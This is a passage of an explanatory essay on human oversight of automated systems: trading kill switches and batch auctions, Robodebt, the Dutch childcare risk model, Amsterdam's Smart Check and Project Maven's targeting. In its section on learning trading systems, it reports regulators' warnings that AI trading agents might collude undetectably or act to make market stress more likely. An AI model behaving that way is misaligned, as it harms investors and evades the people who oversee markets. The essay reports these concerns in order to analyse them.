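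The European Union has also required a kill switch since January 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm there must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange they use. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. During its failure, Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds.

A kill switch shortens $t_{\text{stop}}$ but not $t_{\text{decide}}$. Knight's staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and disconnecting such a large broker on a false alarm would have cut off many customers. That gives people a reason to hesitate when delay loses the most money. Cancelling orders also doesn't undo completed trades, so a firm that presses the switch late still owns whatever its program has bought. An automatic cut-off avoids the delay of waiting for a person to decide. Knight had one that stopped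 trading when losses passed a limit, but it covered only some strategies in another part of the firm and not the router.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Two other ideas slow trading itself. Both aim mainly at making trading fairer, and neither gives a person time to step in.

The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Its own computers receive prices from other exchanges without that delay. When a share's price changes elsewhere, IEX can therefore update customers' orders that track the market price before a faster trader can exploit the old price. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, treating the delay as too short to matter under its rule on immediate access to prices. The delay mainly protects orders that IEX reprices itself, and IEX has only ever handled a few percent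 of US share trading.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in 2015. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so being first by a millionth of a second can decide who gets a trade. Suppose $N$ equally fast firms see the same news, and one of them has posted prices at which it will buy and sell. The news makes those prices out of date, so that firm tries to cancel them while the others race to trade at them first, which the economists call sniping. The firm that posted the prices loses the race $(N-1)/N$ of the time.

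Let $\lambda_i$ be how often ordinary investors come to trade, $\lambda_j$ how often news makes the price jump, $J$ the size of a jump, and $s$ the gap between the posted buying and selling prices. The firm posting prices earns $s/2$ from each investor and loses $J - s/2$ each time another firm snipes it. Firms can choose either role, so in the long run both must pay equally well:

$$\lambda_i \frac{s}{2} - \frac{N-1}{N}\lambda_j\left(J - \frac{s}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{N}\lambda_j\left(J - \frac{s}{2}\right)$$

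which simplifies to

$$\lambda_i \frac{s}{2} = \lambda_j\left(J - \frac{s}{2}\right)$$

If nine investors arrive for every jump and each jump is 10 cents, $s/2$ is one cent. Every investor pays that cent per share to cover the cost of sniping, even though all the firms have the same information. The number of firms cancels out of the equation, so more competition between equally fast firms does not reduce the cost.

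The proposed remedy is a frequent batch auction. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and execute trades at the single price where supply meets demand. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit from its speed only if news arrived in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which is a thousandth of the interval. Otherwise, several firms would reach the same auction and have to compete on price.

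Budish, Cramton and Shim supported the proposal with data on the E-mini in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, firms spent heavily to be faster than one another. The typical duration of a profitable gap between the two prices fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds, but the profit available to the first firm to exploit each gap hardly changed.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured the races directly, using 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. The messages include the losers' failed attempts, which are missing from records of completed trades. For a share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies, a race took place about once a minute and most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for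 more than 80 percent of wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price step. Together, the races cost investors about 0.005 percent of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent, and that races worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange in one autumn, but the existence and speed of the races are well established because the messages record them directly.

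Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions, partly because the cost is too small for most investors to notice, even though it is large for the firms that race. An exchange that switched alone would also risk losing business to those that had not. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders in batches every few seconds but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Batch auctions would not have prevented Knight's losses, since auctions every tenth of a second would run 27,000 times in 45 minutes and Knight's router would have sent orders to all of them.

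### Trading systems that learn

Trading firms increasingly use systems that learn their strategies from data, and regulators have begun to ask whether rules written for fixed programs will still work. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, raised the concern that a trading model might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and then act in ways that make them more likely.

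Committee member Jonathan Hall had already warned in 2024 that learning systems might collude in ways that are hard to detect. He added that heads of trading would answer for what their systems did, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, however, he told members of parliament that the Bank did not at that point see AI in markets as a risk to the whole system, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

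Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened with AI. The Bank disagreed and replied that it was running simulations, including of herding, in which many systems make the same trade at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By then the Bank's own view of the risk had also changed. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and the committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

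In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, described AI as reshaping finance "at speed" in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). The Bank had long maintained that its existing rules were enough, but Seers (2026) reports that Breeden now saw possible gaps. She said the rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if AI agents went wrong. It was also studying whether designers could build public policy goals into what an agent tries to maximise, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

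Warnings continued in November 2026. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Hall again warned about collusion between trading agents, and said they could also make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the full committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was concerned about traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that agents could move customers' deposits out of a bank faster than the bank could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

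These are forecasts, and none of the officials pointed to a crash that a learning system had caused. Some existing rules should also work for learning systems. A price band or a financial limit depends only on orders and prices, so it works the same way whether a program learned its strategy or a person wrote it. Collusion is harder to catch with such rules, because agents can keep prices slightly too high without crossing a limit. Herding is also hard to catch, because firms can all sell together while each stays within its own limits.

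A market-wide kill switch is meant for that last case, but someone would have to define in advance what counts as a fault, and a wave of similar selling can be a sensible response to bad news. If the switch stopped only the AI agents, it could also remove most of the buyers, much as trading firms' own automatic pauses did in individual shares on 6 May 2010.

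## Automated welfare debts and fraud checks in Australia and the Netherlands

Welfare agencies work far more slowly than trading firms. When the Australian government used software to look for overpaid benefits, it gave people 21 days to confirm or correct its figures. Staff still lost control, because the government had removed them from most of the process and the software opened far more cases than they could check. In the Netherlands, officials checked the files that a risk model picked out, but nobody told them why the model had picked those files.

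### How averaging creates a debt

The Australian system, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services. The tax office recorded only what each employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

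Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. If the employer's record covers the whole year, the assumed income for every fortnight is

$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1{,}000$$

The person now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Suppose also, for illustration, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and bill the person for A$5,200. The 10 percent penalty that the department added to such debts would bring the total to A$5,720, even though the person owes nothing.

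Exact employment dates would have prevented this false debt, because the system would have spread the A$26,000 over only the first 13 fortnights. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year. Averaging also fails for anyone whose pay varies within a job. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that ministers and senior officials should have seen that many people on benefits have no steady income.

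### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, described this process in its 2023 report, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints that report's overview. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If this did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide payment details. The department might raise a debt only after these steps.

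Robodebt dropped these steps in most cases. The department sent recipients the employer's figure and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not provide acceptable evidence, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt. It did the same when people logged on and confirmed the annual total, and the department did not warn them how their answer would be used. In January 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister in charge, told the prime minister that the change would "put greater onus on the recipient to explain the discrepancy", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

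Recipients had difficulty meeting that burden. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Some letters went to old addresses. The department also deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that averaging would settle most cases. By 27 January 2017, the online system had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through it.

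The number of cases rose sharply in September 2016, when the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week. Under the old process, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, or about 385 a week. Both 20,000 figures come from the Royal Commission, but the weekly one counts letters, some of which did not lead to a debt. Each letter still opened a case in which somebody had to establish the facts, so giving every new case the same attention as before would have taken about 52 times as many staff.

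The government's main argument for automation was the cost of manual review. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. It expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching, but this estimate depended on keeping staff out of the process. Actual savings fell short. The Commission thought most of the money was probably in the files that officers had already reviewed. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer questions about it.

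### Corrections that stopped at one case

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging income might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

By the end of 2016, the press was widely reporting false debts. The official in charge of the rollout later testified that she had suggested declaring a major incident so that the department could re-examine its assumptions, and that her superior had angrily refused. The department did pause the online system in January 2017, but only to fix practical problems. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system met legal requirements, and ministers cited this finding for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that an official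 intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

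A second court case stopped the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings. That November, almost three years after the first wave of press reports, the government settled the case and announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

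### Refunds, settlements and unfinished reforms

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It announced refunds in May 2020. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million in compensation. At the time, Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known that the system was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

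The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the court had not seen. On 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach set aside the main orders of the old settlement and approved another A$475 million. The new settlement covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death connected to one of the debts. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people will share the money, with payment due before the end of 2026. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case, the average payment will be about A$3,500.

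In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to investigators.

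Changing the rules for future systems has taken longer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle in November 2023, and Parliament changed the law on oversight bodies in 2025. But Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, reports that in July 2026 the government was still only promising to develop a framework for automated decisions.

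In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to put both recommendations into law. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) says the bill would make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory. The bill was still before Parliament at its last recorded stage, on 7 September. Automation has meanwhile spread to other services. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), people who challenge some newer automated assessments cannot get a human decision, because the reviewer can only order the system to decide again.

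### A Dutch risk score without reasons

The Dutch government pays working parents part of the cost of childcare, and the tax authority previously used a risk model to help check their claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model scored each application on how likely it was to contain errors. The model was self-learning, so its scoring changed with experience. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores.

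The model used nationality as a risk factor and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported.

An official had to review each flagged application by hand, so formally there was a human in the loop. But according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the official received no information about why the score was high. An official who knew that nationality had raised the score could have discounted the score. Without that information, the official had only a warning and paperwork to search for problems, which makes automation bias more likely. The AI Incident Database describes officials hastily marking such claims as fraudulent.

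Results like these could make later scores worse. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families each make mistakes in 5 percent of their applications. The model gives the first group higher scores because of nationality, so officials check 400 of its families and only 100 from the second group. On average, they find 20 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. If the developers count every unchecked application as correct, the first group would look four times as risky, and retraining the model on these results would raise that group's scores further.

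The developers could avoid this by training only on the checked applications, where the error rate is 5 percent in both groups. That would not help if the officials' judgements were biased. An official who sees a high score may expect fraud and record an honest mistake as fraud, and the model would learn from that record.

Amnesty describes the result as a discriminatory loop, but the bias did not come only from automatic learning. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* cites a 2020 parliamentary report, according to which civil servants had set the model to give higher scores to parents who were single, had low incomes or had a foreign nationality. Both accounts can be true, because people can choose a model's inputs and software can then adjust how much each one counts. Removing nationality from the inputs would have been only a partial remedy,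 because a self-learning model may use a proxy, such as a postcode, that carries much of the same information.

### Harm from the model and harm from the law

The model influenced which families officials investigated. The consequences for those families depended on the law and on how officials and judges applied it. For years, the tax authority could demand back a whole year's childcare benefit if a parent had not paid, or could not prove they had paid, a small part of the childcare bill. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The journalist Melissa Heikkila reported that the scandal affected tens of thousands of people, including a mother whose nine-year ordeal ended in depression and separation.

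According to BTW Media, a 2024 parliamentary inquiry put the blame well beyond the software, finding that politicians had pressed for tougher enforcement, laws had left officials little room for leniency, and courts had let harsh outcomes stand. Choosing families at random would have spread the harm more evenly, but they would still have faced ruinous bills under the same law. The biased model would still have discriminated under a milder law, but most of the families it wrongly flagged would have faced an unnecessary check rather than years of debt.

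The scandal led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021, and the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Public bodies now describe many of their systems in a national algorithm register. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

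Amsterdam tried to build a model that avoided these faults. The model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out the applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. It used 15 data points and learned from past cases. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city argues that in its tests the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including nationality and age, and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The argument for using such a model is that caseworkers differ in their habits and prejudices, while a model applies one rule to everyone, and testers can measure how that rule affects each group.

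The city also consulted experts and the Participatieraad, a council that represents people on benefits. Council members identified variables that might lead to discrimination. The developers made changes before the pilot began in 2023.

Accounts of the pilot differ. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports positive results on the measures the city had chosen. But the model mostly led to more investigations, although the city had hoped for fewer, and it was hardly better than the existing process at finding applications that needed investigating. An early version had wrongly flagged migrants and men too often, so the developers gave some past cases more weight in training. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical blog post. Correcting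 for bias in past cases may not prevent it among new applicants.

In the pilot, the city could test for fairness only among flagged applicants because it had no results for applications that nobody investigated, just as the bank had none for borrowers it refused.

The city council shared the Participatieraad's concerns about bias and the use of personal data and decided to drop the project. Such distrust is common among benefit recipients and hard to overcome. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who do not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients trust AI, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

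The city found during a pilot that Smart Check did not work as hoped, and stopped using it. It also let journalists at Lighthouse Reports look for faults in the model, which they spent eight months testing. The city ran their tests on confidential records of what investigators had found and gave them the combined results.

### Two reviewers who could not correct the system

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare model |
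|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed arithmetic | Scores that changed with experience |
| Result | A debt of a stated amount | A list of families to investigate |
| Main reviewer | The recipient | A tax official |
| What the reviewer lacked | Old payslips, an explanation of the debt, power to question employers | The reason for the score |

The flaw in the Australian method was easy to find. A newspaper columnist explained in January 2017 that dividing annual wages by 26 would overstate what people earned while on benefits. The department kept averaging wages for almost three more years because the people who understood the problem could not stop it and the department ignored tribunal members' reasoning. Publishing the formula would have helped individual recipients challenge their debts, but would not have forced the department to change its method.

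The Dutch officials, by contrast, could decide what to do with a file but did not know what had made it suspicious. Even a clear explanation for each file might not have exposed the bias, because a pattern across thousands of applications is hard to see one at a time. Someone would also have had to compare the results for different groups. A legal right to human review lets people have their own cases reconsidered, but it does not provide that comparison.

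Consistency is therefore a weaker argument for automation than it first appears. A careless caseworker makes mistakes in some files, while a faulty rule applies the same mistake to every file it covers. The advantage is that a consistent fault is cheap to detect. If Australia's compliance officers had spent one week on 385 of the new cases, chosen at random, they could have estimated the share of false debts with a margin of error of

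$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{385}} \approx 0.05$$

or about five percentage points either way. The department had enough staff for that, but it launched the online system nationwide without properly evaluating its pilot.

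## Project Maven: military targeting from video analysis to the 2026 Iran war

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in surveillance data. It began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video. By 2026 its main product, the Maven Smart System, also ranked targets, suggested which unit should strike them and passed on the order. The people who review a target have to correct any error before the strike, because its victims cannot appeal afterwards as people wrongly billed by Robodebt could.

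### Thirty-eight kinds of object

US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up a team to turn the military's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence. Work's order, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), called for faster use of "big data and machine learning". The team was to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State and add its software to existing military systems in 90-day stages.

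This was still big data analytics in the original sense, because people interpreted whatever the software found. Military staff labelled objects in the images, and developers used the labels to train models to recognise similar objects in new footage. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said the first models would cover 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and did not expect AI to select targets in combat any time soon.

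In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor said they had been driving home from work at an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but a person had to judge during the raid whose it was and whether it was a threat.

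### From finding a target to ordering a strike

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data, took over and became the main contractor for the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of the system. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected the system to 179 sources of data. The system shows data from these sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, on one map.

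Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects one, the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this and moved information between them by hand.

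Since late 2024 the system has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for lists of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

That last step creates a feedback loop, because each round of strikes influences the next list. A damage report may confirm that a missile destroyed the building at the given coordinates without showing that the building was military. If developers also trained models on such reports, they would have to treat whether the missile hit its target and whether the target was military as separate questions, or a strike on the wrong building would count as a success.

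The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Its users include staff in every US military service, and NATO allies also use it. Most users probably never review a strike, so the number of users is a poor guide to how many people do.

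### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. This sounds too fast for anyone to check, but several teams can work at once. If $N$ teams work around the clock and share $n$ targets a day equally, the time each team has for one target, in minutes, is

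$$t = \frac{1{,}440\,N}{n}$$

| Review teams working at once | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 14 hours |

Planners could also have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, giving them more time than the table suggests. Reviewers might have only a few minutes to assess a missile launcher that turns up on a road during the war, however many teams are on duty. To judge whether human review was meaningful, an outsider would therefore need to know, as well as the pace, how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent on each, and how many they rejected. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear.

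In an exercise in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.

If a hypothetical cell handled 1,000 targets a day and each member worked 12 hours, a staff of 2,000 could give each target 24 hours of human work, while a staff of 20 could give it about 14 minutes. These figures don't describe the war in Iran, but they show that the human work available for each target depends as much on staffing as on pace.

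### Which minutes the software saves

The military says that people make the final decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". AI could turn work that once took hours or days "into seconds", according to remarks quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

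Cukor has given the best argument that such a speed-up need not reduce scrutiny. Before this technology, he said, staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. These percentages are his recollection rather than a measurement, but at those proportions software could make the work ten times as fast by speeding up only the clerical part. A target that took 100 minutes would take 10 if data gathering fell from 97 minutes to 7, and the reviewer would still have 3 minutes to judge it.

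Critics doubt that reviewers use those minutes to question the software. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in experiments. Cukor's division also omits a benefit of gathering data by hand, which is that someone who fetches a satellite photograph from one system and a target record from another may notice a conflict between them. A reviewer who receives the two already merged has less reason to look for a conflict and may assume that the software has checked for one.

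### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities said at least 175 people died. A later Bloomberg investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

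Within two weeks, a preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were responsible. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "targeting error" and that the military had mistaken the school for part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to it. The building had once belonged to that base. Central Command officers had worked out the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

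Correct information existed but did not reach the people choosing targets. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays details that US officials gave American reporters in September. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the Iranian primary school that was later hit. A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

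People also missed later chances to catch the mistake. Officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Central Command had earlier cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one and refilled only a handful of posts for the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

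Accounts of Maven's role in the strike have changed. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. RUSI's commentary also calls it a human error, made worse by the cuts to civilian protection. By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the target files. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

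These accounts are compatible. People left an out-of-date record in the database, and some of their colleagues then relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. The evidence for that reliance comes from officials describing a review that the Pentagon has not published, so how much it contributed is not yet known. The out-of-date record is better established, because both the preliminary inquiry and the later reports describe it.

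More time would not necessarily have saved the school. Even with 72 minutes, a team that had only the old record would have identified the building as military. A reviewer with a recent photograph might have seen the football pitch within a minute. A more useful safeguard would have been an automatic rule that held back any target until someone had checked it against recent images. Knight Capital's order router lacked a similar automatic control.

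Spot checks would have exposed Robodebt's false debts, but they are much less likely to catch a rare error. If five of 1,000 targets had become civilian buildings, a team that re-examined 100 targets chosen at random would miss all five about 59 percent of the time. Planners would instead have to check every target whose file was old.

The military has also been slow to learn from the error. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which covered basic questions such as whether the strike had hit its intended target. Months later, leaders had still not ordered the standard third stage, an intelligence review that would help determine what went wrong. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school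 strike* that in July members of Congress demanded the findings of the wider investigation. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Somalia before and after Maven

For an article produced jointly with the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi looked for a pattern across alleged US strikes in Somalia, because a single strike cannot show whether AI makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. US forces began using Maven there in December 2017, and its developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Airwars had been recording the strikes for years, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after.

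| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could be due to chance, because it is small and there were so few strikes in the first period.

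The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, notes that President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that a strike there would not harm civilians. Looser rules allow more strikes and riskier ones, so they could explain both increases even if AI played no part.

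The figures therefore cannot show that Maven caused deaths or rule out that it prevented some. They do support Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence of the reduction in harm that the technology's supporters had claimed. A fair test would compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, but outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

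### Rules for weapons that choose their own targets

The law of war already covers strikes like the one on Minab, whatever software the attacker uses. It requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the United States "clearly did not do" this in Minab. Checking a target against satellite images that were already on sale seems feasible. The law does not set a minimum time for review or a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

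The main US policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. RUSI's commentary notes that words such as "appropriate" let armed forces vary how much people are involved from task to task.

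Maven falls outside that approval process as long as a person orders each strike, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition does not require that the person have enough time or information to refuse a strike, so Maven would fall outside it even if an officer approved every suggestion within seconds.

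On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) said the memorandum could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

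The same memorandum also weakens the limits that AI suppliers set in their contracts. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to remove terms that restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic is challenging in court. Under the memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Contracts must also prevent suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). This rule is defensible because a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would endanger the troops who rely on it, but it leaves the decision to stop such a system almost entirely with the government that uses it.

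The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

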